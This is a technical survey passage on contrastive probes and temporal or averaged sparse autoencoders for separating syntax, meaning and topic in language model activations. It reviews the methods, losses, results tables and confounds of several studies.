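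Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, go further and try to find a separate axis for each concept that affects a language model's behaviour. They place a nonlinear network on the model's final layer and train it with an objective they call contrastive, though it is not InfoNCE. The researcher supplies classes of behaviour, such as a high, medium or low probability of refusing a request. One part of the loss trains the network's few outputs to predict the class. The other part takes two classes and requires that changing a single output can turn some example from one into some example from the other.

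Goyal and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true concepts, up to their order and scale, under two assumptions. The behaviour must depend on the concepts through a log-linear formula, and each concept must have a pair of classes that differ only in that concept. The second assumption removes the freedom to rotate the axes, because a rotation would turn a change along one axis into a change along several.

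They tested this on short biographies, using the person's gender and income level to construct four classes of behaviour. For Llama-3.1-8B, the disentanglement score, which is 1 when each coordinate reflects only one concept, was 0.86. The same kind of map trained without the one-coordinate requirement scored 0.05. They also tested sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of rarely active features. The best score from any layer was 0.76, even though they used the true labels to pick the most predictive feature for each concept. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because they chose its settings by the disentanglement score on validation data, which requires knowing the true concepts. For refusals, where nobody knows the true concepts, they reused the settings from the biographies. The method produced two axes, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. Their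 evidence is a plot of how harmful, harmless and merely harmful-sounding prompts separate.

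## Different words in the same sentence structure

Two sentences can have the same grammatical structure without sharing any content words. In "Neural networks are interesting" and "Maple syrup is delicious", "networks" and "syrup" are both the main noun of the subject. In "I study neural networks", the word "networks" is in the object. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for a linear map that places the first "networks" close to "syrup" and far from the second "networks". This was an early and unusually complete attempt to remove word identity from activations while keeping structure that many sentences share.

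The experiment used ELMo and BERT, which are older models, so we can't tell from its numbers how well the method would work on a current model, but later studies have similar designs.

### Pairs made by replacing words

Ravfogel and colleagues produced sentences with the same structure but different words by using BERT to rewrite sentences from Wikipedia. They could have searched a corpus that linguists had already parsed, but they didn't want to tell the probe in advance which kind of structure to find. Their program goes through a sentence from left to right, hides one word at a time, and replaces it with one of BERT's 30 most likely predictions for the gap, provided it has the same part of speech as the original. A few dozen words, mostly function words such as "the", never change. Each replacement stays in place while BERT predicts the next word, so the variant drifts away from the original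 meaning.

One of the original sentences was "When a train ticket is purchased, a contract is established". The program kept "when", "a" and "is" and replaced the other words, producing variants such as "When a travel document is acquired, a settlement is declared" and "When a winning bid is announced, a winner is created". The fourth word of each version is the subject of the first clause, so "ticket", "document" and "bid" count as corresponding words.

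The dataset contained six variants of each of 150,000 sentences, or 900,000 in all. From these groups of variants, the researchers drew 1.5 million pairs for training and 200,000 for evaluation.

### The triplet loss

The probe f is a single linear layer that turns 2,048 numbers into 75. For ELMo, the 2,048 numbers are a word's vectors from the last two layers, joined end to end. For BERT, they are the average of the word's vectors over all layers, joined to its vector from layer 16. Training changes only the linear layer, so both language models stay frozen.

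Training compares differences between words, not single words. Suppose the anchor sentence is the one about the train ticket and the positive sentence is the one about the travel document. The program samples two word positions, say 4 and 6, and uses them in both sentences:

anchor: f(ticket) − f(purchased)

positive: f(document) − f(acquired)

The loss pulls these two vectors together. The negative is the same kind of difference, taken from two words in a sentence outside the group. Both words in a difference come from one sentence, unlike the matched pairs subtracted in steering.

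Because f is linear, subtraction cancels anything that all the word vectors in a sentence share, such as a trace of the topic. The loss therefore does not penalise the probe for leaving that trace in the projections of single words, which the evaluations use.

For each anchor, the program searches a batch of 500 anchors and uses the closest one from a different group as the negative. This makes the negative hard, but the program doesn't select it for sharing the anchor's words. Many Wikipedia sentences contain a noun followed by a passive verb, so the closest anchor from another group may have exactly the same structure, which makes it a false negative. The probe can then separate the two only by using other details, such as the positions of the words in the sentence.

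If d₊ is the cosine distance from anchor to positive and d₋ the distance from anchor to negative, the published loss is

L = exp(d₊) / ( exp(d₊) + exp(d₋) )

Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity. Writing s₊ and s₋ for the similarities, the loss becomes

L = 1 / ( 1 + exp(s₊ − s₋) )

The triplet loss, L, is the probability that a softmax over two candidates, at a temperature of 1, would give to the wrong one. InfoNCE with the same candidates and temperature is −log(1 − L). With similarities of 0.9 for the right candidate and 0.5 for the wrong one, the triplet loss is 0.40 and InfoNCE is 0.51.

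Both losses fall as the gap between s₊ and s₋ grows, but at different rates. The slope with respect to the gap has size L(1 − L) for the triplet loss and L for InfoNCE. These are 0.25 and 0.50 if the two candidates tie, and 0.20 and 0.73 if the negative is ahead by 1. The triplet loss therefore has a smaller slope on a triplet that is badly wrong, which probably makes it less sensitive to faulty pairs. InfoNCE also normally compares the positive with many negatives at once, whereas the triplet loss here uses only the closest one.

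### Clusters and nearest neighbours

To see whether the projection groups words by grammatical role, Ravfogel and colleagues ran an automatic parser on Wikipedia sentences. The parser arranges each sentence as a tree and labels each word's relation to its parent, such as subject or direct object. They sorted the word vectors into clusters with K-means and measured purity, the average share of a cluster's words that have its most common label. For ELMo, the projection raised purity only from 22.6% to 24.3% with 10 clusters, but from 26.8% to 33.4% with 20, from 32.6% to 42.1% with 40, and from 36.4% to 48.0% with 80. The clusters were still mixed, with purity below 50% in every case.

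A plot of 15,000 words shows one reason the gain depends on the number of clusters. Adjectives formed a single group in the original ELMo vectors but split into several after projection, depending on whether they belonged to a subject, an object or a prepositional phrase. This split may reflect finer structure, but it could also reflect position, since subjects usually come early in an English sentence.

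The next test used 400,000 content words from unaltered sentences outside the training set. For each word, the researchers found the word with the closest vector and checked what the two had in common. The "path to the root" in the table is the list of phrases that contain the word. For example, in "They saw the moon with the telescope", "telescope" is in a noun phrase inside a prepositional phrase inside a verb phrase.

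| Nearest neighbour has the same | ELMo, original | ELMo, projected | Untrained ELMo, projected | BERT, original | BERT, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 58.0% | 69.9% | 46.1% | 54.9% | 68.1% |
| Relation of the parent word | 47.3% | 60.3% | 43.0% | 43.2% | 56.5% |
| Full path to the root | 16.6% | 25.3% | 14.2% | 14.6% | 22.1% |
| Word | 73.6% | 28.4% | 68.0% | 82.9% | 31.9% |

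Agreement on shorter paths rose too. For ELMo, the share of neighbours with the same first two steps rose from 56.6% to 73.5%, and the share with the same first three steps rose from 35.3% to 52.3%. The correlation between the two words' depths in the tree rose from 0.448 to 0.561.

Part of the original vectors' score comes from word identity. Some words nearly always have the same role, so a neighbour will often have the right relation just because it is the same word. To control for this, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on the parts of speech whose roles vary most. The original ELMo vectors then matched the relation 50.9% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the projected ones.

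The untrained ELMo column is the most useful control. The researchers gave ELMo random weights and trained a new map on its vectors with the same pairs and loss. The result was worse than trained ELMo's original vectors on every measure of structure, and it hardly reduced matches of the same word. The pairs and the loss alone therefore don't explain the improvement, which also depends on what ELMo learned from text.

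### Parsing from a few examples

If the 75 numbers hold mostly structure, a parser should be able to learn from them with few labelled sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a standard parser on between 50 and 500 sentences, varying only its input, and compared the 75 numbers with four baselines. The first was the full ELMo vector. The second and third were smaller versions of that vector, one produced by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and the other by a matrix trained together with the parser. The fourth used no word vectors, only each word's correct part of speech.

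The table gives the percentage of words for which the parser found both the right parent and the right relation. The figure in brackets is the percentage for which it found the right parent, regardless of the relation.

| Input to the parser | 50 sentences | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech only | 60 (66) | 65 (71) | 71 (77) | 75 (80) |
| ELMo, 2,048 dimensions | 52 (60) | 64 (71) | 75 (81) | 82 (87) |
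| ELMo, PCA to 75 | 55 (63) | 65 (72) | 73 (79) | 79 (85) |
| ELMo, matrix trained with parser | 55 (68) | 65 (76) | 75 (83) | 82 (88) |
| ELMo, contrastive projection to 75 | 61 (69) | 70 (78) | 76 (82) | 83 (87) |

The contrastive projection beats full ELMo by nine points with 50 sentences but by only one point with 500, where the matrix trained with the parser is slightly better at finding parents. With 50 sentences, though, the correct parts of speech alone score 60, so the projection has only a tiny advantage over a very simple input. The projection is most useful at 100 sentences, where it beats every baseline by at least five points on the stricter score.

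PCA keeps as many dimensions as the contrastive map, but it falls behind full ELMo as the training set grows. This fits the arithmetic example, in which the direction of greatest variation corresponded to identity, not the shared property. The comparison slightly favors the contrastive map, which had already learned from 150,000 sentences with automatic part-of-speech tags. However, when Ravfogel and colleagues generated the data without the part-of-speech rule, they saw no major differences.

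### What the projection failed to remove

After projection, 28.4% of ELMo's nearest neighbours were still the same word. This figure probably understates the leakage, because it doesn't count synonyms. Among the published examples, the nearest neighbour of "projectile" changed from another "projectile" to "weapon", that of "lets" became "allows", and that of "examined" became "studied". Other pairs are less alike in meaning, such as "director" and "mother". The researchers did not train a classifier to recover the original word from the 75 numbers, so we don't know how much information about the word's identity a stronger method could extract.

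The pairing rule helps to explain why meaning survived. BERT's replacements must fit their context, so they are often close in meaning to the original words, as "acquired" is to "purchased". If partners tend to have related meanings, the loss favours keeping some of that meaning. A few unusual words also remain unchanged, such as the name "lake-hanford", which appears in several variants of one sentence about a building.

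Other variants lost their structure altogether. In one variant of a sentence about not giving a group of Wikipedia editors the "reviewer right", the second half reads "we're not calling to quote comics the way hello". Ravfogel and colleagues judge the average variant to be grammatical and similar in structure to its source, but they warn that BERT may miss subtler distinctions. For example, "she tried to leave" and "she seemed to leave" look alike, but only "tried" describes something she does.

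Bansal and colleagues prove that bad pairs leave the subspace unchanged, but their proof covers only random errors. The errors here aren't random, because a broken variant still has the same function words in the same places as its source. Pairing the two teaches the probe to match that pattern of function words even when the grammatical relations have changed.

### Syntax and meaning in larger models

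Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied the same separation in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and repeated the study in Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b. Their method takes averages instead of training a contrastive probe, and it uses no negatives. They collected 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words in 96 templates, each a fixed sequence of parts of speech. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" have the same template. Sentences paired by template had an average word overlap of only 0.1.

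The average activation of the sentences that share a template is a syntax centroid. For meaning, the researchers averaged the activations of a sentence's translations into six languages. Neither average includes the sentence under study. To remove syntax from a sentence's activation x, they subtract its component along the syntax centroid S:

x − ( (x·S) / |S|² ) S

They remove meaning in the same way. Two tests show the effect. In the first, a linear classifier predicts the sentence's template. In the second, an English paraphrase of the sentence must rank among the three candidates most similar to it. The figures are for DeepSeek-V3, at the best layer for each test.

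| Component removed | Template correct | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Own syntax centroid | 10% | 90% |
| Own meaning centroid | 85% | 66% |
| Another template's syntax centroid | 81% | 85% |
| Another sentence's meaning centroid | 85% | 83% |

Each removal lowers accuracy on its own test much more than on the other, and removing an unrelated centroid has little effect. The smaller models show the same pattern, with template accuracy falling to 1%, about chance for 96 templates. But the researchers trained the classifier on unaltered activations and did not retrain it after the removal. Its failure shows that the evidence it relied on is gone, but a new classifier might still find the template elsewhere in the activation.

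A second measure, which gives less clear-cut results, compares whole neighbourhoods. It checks whether sentences that are close together have paraphrases, or partners with the same template, that are also close together. It is 0 for unrelated sets and 1 for perfect agreement. Removing meaning barely affected the agreement between sentences with the same template, but removing syntax clearly lowered the agreement between sentences and their paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that syntax is easier to isolate than meaning. They suggest that removing syntax also removes information that meaning depends on, such as a noun's position relative to the verb.

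Yet the same removal made the correct paraphrase slightly easier to find. The two results are compatible if a shared template makes unrelated sentences look alike. Removing the template would then help single out one paraphrase while disturbing the wider arrangement of sentences.

The separation is also incomplete, because the two centroids account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the activations in the middle layers. Some of the rest may be syntax and meaning that an average cannot capture.

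The closest recent successor to the 2020 experiment, Saha, Bergen and Khosla's *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), does train a contrastive map. It uses three frozen models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. The map is an invertible square matrix, so it discards no information. Its output is divided into a syntax block, a meaning block and a remainder, and the syntax and meaning blocks each have their own loss, closely related to InfoNCE. The positive for syntax is a sentence written by another language model with the same template but different words, and the positive for meaning is a paraphrase.

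They tested each block on two retrieval tasks with hard negatives. One task was to find a sentence with the query's structure among 70 paraphrases of the query, and the other was to find a paraphrase among 70 sentences with the query's structure. In GPT-2 XL, the meaning block ranked the structural match first only 5% as often as the syntax block did, and the syntax block ranked the paraphrase first 21% as often as the meaning block did. When the matrix could only rotate the activations, these figures rose to 15% and 52%. When it could only sort individual neurons into groups, the two blocks did equally well, so syntax and meaning are not separated into different neurons in this model.

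These are ratios, and a low ratio doesn't mean that either block succeeded often. A block could also match the sentences by function words alone, just as the 2020 probe could. In the published example of a shared structure, all ten sentences contain "through", "their" and "when", as in "Soldiers march through mud on their boots when retreating". Saha and colleagues report that sentences with the same template rarely have the same token in the same position, but that measure misses shared words whenever an earlier word takes up a different number of tokens. They ran their random-label control only on image models, and they did not test whether removing a block changes what a language model writes.

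### Word position as a confound

In the 2020 experiment, the anchor and the positive use the same two positions, so the two words are the same distance apart in both. Position also matters in DeepSeek-V3. When Acevedo and colleagues joined the last six tokens in order, the similarity between sentences with the same template was above 0.7 in every layer. When they averaged the tokens instead, which discards the order, the similarity was lower in every layer but still above 0.4.

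This confound can be serious in structural probes. A structural probe is a linear map trained on parsed sentences so that the distance between two projected words matches the number of steps between them in the parse tree. It is meant to recover similar information to a contrastive probe, though it is not contrastive itself. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7b and BERT-large, and found that the probes tend to link words simply because they are close together in the sentence. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For very deeply nested words, the probes did no better than the raw activations.

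Word predictability had little effect on the probes, which suggests that they don't depend on familiar word combinations. Overall, they still recovered structure far more accurately than the raw activations did. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, add that across a range of model sizes and architectures, accuracy differs considerably from one grammatical relation to another, so a single average can hide relations that a probe recovers badly.

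A contrastive probe could avoid part of this problem with better pairs. For example, adding an adverb to only one of the two sentences would change the verb's position and its distance from the subject without changing the relation between the two words, so the probe could no longer rely on position or distance.

### From grammatical role to operation

Whether a word is the subject of a sentence is a property of the input, and a model could work it out from word order in one sentence and from the form of the verb in another. A subspace that groups subjects together is therefore only indirect evidence that the model applies the same operation to all of them. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) gives a reason for caution, because it found that how well probes recover syntax from a model does not explain how well the model does on targeted tests of grammar.

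Knowing a word's grammatical role is also different from knowing who did what to whom. The subject does the saving in "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer", but is the one saved in "The author was saved by the lawyer". *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) built such variants from 94 sentences and compared their activations in BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon. If the activations mainly reflected the event, "The lawyer saved the author" should be closer to the passive version, which describes the same event, than to the version with the roles reversed.

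People's similarity ratings depended on the event a sentence described, whereas similarity between the models' activations depended on syntax. Denning and colleagues found little information about who did what to whom in any subset of the hidden units. They found it in some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, where it did not depend on syntax. At least in these models, a probe trained only on hidden states could therefore detect syntax but miss a computational step shared by sentences with different syntax.

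## Neighbouring tokens of the same text

Ravfogel and colleagues had to rewrite 150,000 sentences to get their pairs. Neighbouring tokens in ordinary text can serve as pairs without any rewriting, because a passage usually keeps its subject from one word to the next while the grammar keeps changing. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) used such pairs to sort the features of two frozen language models into those that track meaning and those that track grammar. Their loss includes a form of InfoNCE, but they trained a much larger map than a linear probe, and it also has to reconstruct the activations.

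### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. An encoder turns the activation x into a set of feature values f(x), and a decoder turns these back into an approximation of x:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The step σ sets most of the values to zero and leaves the rest positive. A feature with a positive value is active and adds its column of W_dec to the reconstruction. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂. Because few features are active at once, researchers can often describe a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

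Many autoencoder features detect only a particular word or a bit of formatting. For example, one public autoencoder for Google's Gemma2-2b has a feature for the word "The" at the start of sentences. Bhalla and colleagues blame the training method, which treats each token separately, and doubt that the model itself lacks richer structure. *Priors in time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues, in Bayesian terms, that standard sparse autoencoders assume concepts are independent across time, while the activations of language models have a rich structure over time.

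### The split and the loss

Bhalla and colleagues assume that an activation is the sum of two parts. One comes from high-level variables, such as the subject of the text, which stay nearly constant within a text. The other comes from low-level variables, such as a word's grammatical gender, which change from token to token. They therefore reserve the first 20% of the features for high-level information and leave the other 80% for low-level information. Writing z for the values of the high-level features and W_high for their columns of the decoder, the two reconstruction losses are

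L_H = ‖x − (W_high z + b_dec)‖²

L_L = ‖x − (W_dec f(x) + b_dec)‖²

L_H requires the high-level features to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and L_L lets the low-level features supply what is missing. This nesting comes from the earlier Matryoshka autoencoder.

The contrastive loss applies only to the high-level features. Take a batch of N pairs of adjacent tokens. Let zᵢ be the high-level features of the later token in pair i, z′ᵢ those of the earlier token, and s the cosine similarity. Then

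C = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, z′ⱼ)) ] − (1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zⱼ, z′ᵢ)) ]

and the full loss for the batch is

L = Σᵢ (L_H + L_L) + αC

with α = 1. The first half of C asks which earlier token belongs to a given later one, and the second half asks the reverse. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, write the second half this way when they reimplement the method. As Bhalla and colleagues print it, the second half has the later token as its anchor too, which makes it a repeat of the first. They shuffle the pairs before forming batches, so most of the negatives come from other texts.

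The negatives prevent the high-level features from becoming constant. If z were the same for every token, each half of C would equal log N, the loss for guessing, whereas a penalty on only the squared difference between zᵢ and z′ᵢ would be zero. L_H also penalises constant features, since they can't reconstruct varied activations, but the negatives still help. When Bhalla and colleagues used only the squared difference on Pythia-160m, a small open model, probe accuracy fell by 7 points for naming a text's subject and by 10 points for identifying the text. The high-level features also became less smooth, although the penalty directly targeted smoothness.

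The loss has no temperature, which is the same as τ = 1, so differences in similarity change it only slightly. Feature values are never negative, so the cosine lies between 0 and 1. With 1,024 pairs, even a perfect code, with a similarity of 1 for the partner and 0 for everything else, has a loss of 5.93 in each half, compared with 6.93 for guessing. If 20 of the other texts share the anchor's topic, a code that records only the topic has a loss of 5.97, so telling those texts apart barely lowers the loss. Wang and colleagues use τ = 0.1, which lowers the loss of the perfect code to 0.05 but that of the topic code only to 3.05. Their version therefore rewards features much more strongly for identifying the individual text.

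The encoder has more than 3,000 high-level features, while an activation has 768 dimensions in Pythia-160m and 2,304 in Gemma2-2b, so the linear part of the encoder can preserve the entire activation. The encoder discards information when σ sets values to zero, and which values it zeroes depends on the token. Tokens with different active features therefore have codes in different small sets of directions. This means the high-level features don't form a linear subspace like that of a small matrix W, and there is no single complement to subtract and examine.

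### Reconstruction, smoothness and probing

Bhalla and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the Pile, a large text collection, using layer 8 of Pythia-160m and layer 12 of Gemma2-2b. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 features, with an average of 20 active per token. They compared the temporal autoencoder with a Matryoshka autoencoder, which had the same 20:80 split but no contrastive loss, and with a plain BatchTopK autoencoder, named after the rule it uses to choose active features.

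The smoothness score in the table is based on a feature's largest change between neighbouring tokens, divided by the change in the activation. Lower values mean smoother features. For the description score, a language model writes a description of each feature and then uses it to predict which examples activate the feature.

| Model and autoencoder | Variance explained | Smoothness, all features | High-level | Low-level | Description score |
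|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, temporal | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.85 |
| Gemma, temporal | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.83 |

The contrastive loss worsens reconstruction only slightly and hardly changes the overall smoothness of the features. It mainly sorts them, putting features that change little between neighbouring tokens in the high-level group and those that change sharply in the low-level group.

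To find out what the features represent, Bhalla and colleagues took 20 tokens from each of many questions in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained probes to predict three labels for each token, using between 1 and 20 features or all of them. The semantic label was the question's subject, such as "High School European History". The contextual label was the question's ID number, and the syntactic label was the word's part of speech. The temporal autoencoder clearly beat both baselines on subject and question number, with little or no loss on part of speech. Results on Wikipedia and a third text collection showed the same pattern. The paper reports these accuracies only in graphs.

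Separate probes on the two groups showed that the high-level features were better for predicting meaning and context, but that both groups held grammatical information equally. The high-level features keep grammatical information because the reconstruction loss, L_H, requires them to reconstruct the current token's activation, including the parts that depend on its part of speech.

### What stays the same within a text

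The pairing rule rewards any feature that two neighbouring tokens share and other texts lack. These features include the topic, the language, the author's style, the format and anything else specific to the document. All of them count as content in the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues. Since the negatives are mostly random other texts, the probe could find the partner from document identity alone. A second text on the same topic would be a useful positive for learning the topic, but in this loss it is a false negative.

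The rule also favours lasting states over operations that happen at one point in the text. In "47 + 25 =", a feature that is active only when the model adds the numbers might fire at the equals sign and not at "25". The two tokens are partners, so this difference lowers their similarity and raises the loss. A feature for "text full of arithmetic" would stay active at both.

Bhalla and colleagues tried a variant that draws the positive at random from up to 24 tokens back, instead of always using the previous token. Probes with five features were then 11 points more accurate on the question, but 10 points less accurate on the part of speech and 2 points less accurate on the subject. Tokens that are further apart have less grammar in common but still belong to the same text. In this test, the longer range made the features better at distinguishing individual texts but not at capturing general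 meaning. Enlarging the high-level group to half of all features had a similar effect, raising accuracy by 9 points on the question and 2 on the subject and lowering it by 8 on the part of speech.

Several of the paper's other results could come from document identity as easily as from meaning. A feature tied to one document would be perfectly smooth within it. It would also switch at the joins between texts, as the most active features did when the researchers spliced together a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. Some features also stayed active into the next, unrelated text, which Bhalla and colleagues take as a sign that the model may retain earlier context.

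The probe for a question's subject is a better test, but it isn't conclusive. If the test questions also appeared in the probe's training data, the probe could predict the subject by identifying each question, without any general feature for the subject. Bhalla and colleagues don't say whether they did. The probes with only a few features are more convincing, because five features can hardly identify every question on a subject individually.

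The case study on safety data controls for identity better. Its data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, from which people chose the less harmful one. The researchers compared each feature's average value on chosen and rejected replies. Anything that identifies the conversation is present in both replies, so it should largely cancel. A feature specific to one conversation would also have little effect on an average over 1,000 pairs. Features that were stronger in rejected replies included "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions", but also "transition words and phrases", "phone numbers" and "the word the". Rejected replies were longer (49.2 tokens on average, compared with 37.8), and Bhalla and colleagues attribute some of the less relevant features to this difference. They suggest that raters often preferred a short, irrelevant reply to a long,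 harmful one.

Steering also tests whether a feature works outside the texts it came from. The researchers raised the value of one feature while Gemma2-2b generated text, and a larger model graded whether the output contained the concept and remained coherent. Over 30 features and nine strengths, the temporal autoencoder offered a better trade-off between concept and coherence than either a Matryoshka autoencoder trained on the same data or a public autoencoder. In one example, the model was given the words "We find" and steered towards medical case reports at the highest strength shown. It wrote a readable case report with the temporal autoencoder's feature and a string of repeated digits with the corresponding Matryoshka feature. The comparison with the public autoencoder is less fair, because its features have narrower descriptions that are harder to satisfy. Steering tests the direction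 a feature adds to the model's activations, and that direction can have a general effect even if the encoder activates the feature on only some of the relevant texts.

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that features persist even without a contrastive loss. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on the same two models and measured how long an activation stays aligned with a feature's direction after the feature fires. The alignment faded more slowly in real documents than in a control made of sentences from different documents, so some of the persistence must come from the document as a whole and not just the sentence. But in the control, the topic and the document's identity change together, so it can't show which of the two persists.

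Luo and colleagues also object that the experimenter has to decide in advance how many features should be high-level. In their alternative, each feature has a state h that combines its previous state with its new value a:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

Training sets a separate λ between 0 and 1 for each feature, using only the reconstruction loss. With λ = 0, the feature depends on the current token alone, and with λ = 0.99, an old value loses half its weight after about 69 tokens. Most features ended up fast, and a small group ended up slow. A probe that used only the slowest features predicted a text's subject nearly as well as a probe that used features selected with the subject labels, so long-lasting features can be found without contrastive pairs. The temporal crosscoders in *Crosscoding Through Time* can also find features that span several tokens, and they outperformed other architectures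 in both synthetic settings and in two of four real-world ones.

### Averaging over longer passages

Two other criticisms concern different parts of the temporal autoencoder's loss. Wang and colleagues argue that the loss still rewards surface detail because it requires reconstructing individual tokens. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, question the idea that meaning varies smoothly. They observe that features for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions in a text. If so, a feature for a concept that the whole passage expresses will often fire on one token but not on its neighbour, and the contrastive loss will penalise the feature for this.

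Both groups average the activations over a passage before encoding them. Details that vary from token to token tend to average out, while a concept that appears at scattered positions still contributes to the mean. Der and colleagues average over one turn of a conversation (a single message from the user or the assistant) and train a standard sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the mean. Wang and colleagues do the same with chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and call this Mean-Chunk. Neither method is contrastive, because neither uses pairs or negatives.

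A second version by Wang and colleagues, Cross-Chunk, does use pairs. It encodes the mean activation of one chunk and predicts the mean activation of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so neither mean is affected by the other chunk's text. In a temporal autoencoder, by contrast, the later of two adjacent tokens has received information from the earlier one through attention. Cross-Chunk minimises squared error and needs no negatives, because its target comes from the frozen model. Training cannot change that target, so a constant output would leave a large error.

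Wang and colleagues trained all their autoencoders on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens of text. One test used the code of a passage to rank 749 candidates of equal length, and counted a success if another passage from the same document ranked in the top five. The two passages had few words in common. The success rate was 77.0% for Cross-Chunk and 64.1% for the temporal autoencoder, the better of the two token-level methods. The wrong candidates came from other documents and were not matched by topic, so the score reflects both topic and document identity.

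A test on scientific papers from eight fields separates the two better. It assigns each newer paper to the most common field among the ten older papers with the most similar codes. No paper appears in both sets, so recognising a particular document doesn't help.

| Autoencoder | Newer papers assigned to the right field |
|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 74.5% |
| Temporal | 74.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | 73.6% |
| Cross-Chunk | 77.4% |

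The temporal autoencoder was better than BatchTopK at finding passages from the same document but no better at assigning new papers to a field. One would expect this if the autoencoder's contrastive loss mainly adds information about the particular text. It isn't proof, because the comparison used all the features, including the 80% that the contrastive loss doesn't apply to, and because Wang and colleagues trained with a lower temperature than Bhalla and colleagues.

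They also took 1,000 random features from each autoencoder and had a language model judge whether each represented a concept or a surface pattern. The model judged 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features to be concepts, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for the temporal autoencoder. Four in five of the temporal autoencoder's features are low-level by design, so its overall share can't show how general its high-level features are.

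In a test on backtracking, where a text abandons one plan for another, Mean-Chunk detected 66% of passages from which the experimenters had removed cue words such as "wait". Both token-level autoencoders detected under 5%, although the temporal one had the best recall across all the unaltered reasoning passages. The experimenters specifically removed words that had activated the token-level features, so the test was harder for those autoencoders than for Mean-Chunk.

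Der and colleagues compared how well features identify a text and how well they describe it. They ran Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as the frozen model on conversations and used a language model as the judge. In the identification test, the judge received descriptions of a turn's active features and picked that turn from ten candidates. In the description test, it received two lists of features and chose the one that better covered a structured summary of the turn, including its content, form and voice. Each test covered 2,000 turns.

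| Features | Turn identified | Comparisons of descriptions won |
|---|---|---|
| Per token, ranked by highest value in the turn | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Per token, ranked by sum over the turn | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |

The ordinary per-token features were best at identifying a turn because their descriptions include its unusual words, while the turn-averaged features described more fully what the turn was like. For example, one reply wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, whereas the per-token features covered only digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand and acknowledge that the judge's verdicts depend on the prompt's wording. The turn-averaged features also scored highest on a separate measure, based on the similarity between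 feature descriptions and the summary, but by a small margin (0.663, compared with 0.647 and 0.617 for the two per-token rankings).

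## Matching activations to images and to class names

In the experiments on syntax and on neighbouring tokens, both members of a pair came from texts that the same language model had read. A researcher can instead match an activation to a fixed reference, such as a picture of the scene the text describes or the name of the class the text belongs to. This makes the projection easier to interpret, because the probe can use only what the activation shares with the reference.

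### Words and image regions

Ilharco and colleagues took most of their pairs from MS-COCO, a collection of about 120,000 images with 600,000 captions. An object detector found the objects in each image and represented each one as a vector of 2,048 numbers. If a caption contained the detector's name for an object, such as "cat", the word's last-layer activations and the object's vector formed a positive pair. The probe maps the word's activations into the space of the image vectors, which stay fixed, and scores each candidate by its dot product with the result.

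The distractors are the other image regions in the batch. Two regions drawn at random show the same kind of object about 1.2% of the time, so in a batch of 3,072 each word is compared with a few dozen distractors from its own category. Knowing that the word is "cat" doesn't help to tell these apart, so the loss also rewards details that distinguish one cat from another.

The table gives results for 1,000 words from object categories that the probe never saw in training. GloVe is an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. ViLBERT-MT learned from images as well as text, but here it received only the captions.

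| Text representation | Correct region ranked first | Correct region in top five | Correct category ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.0% |
| Scrambled categories (control) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| GloVe | 5.1% | 18.5% | 87.3% |
| ALBERT base | 8.7% | 28.8% | 84.4% |
| RoBERTa base | 11.6% | 34.4% | 90.4% |
| T5 large | 11.8% | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| BERT base | 12.0% | 36.0% | 88.1% |
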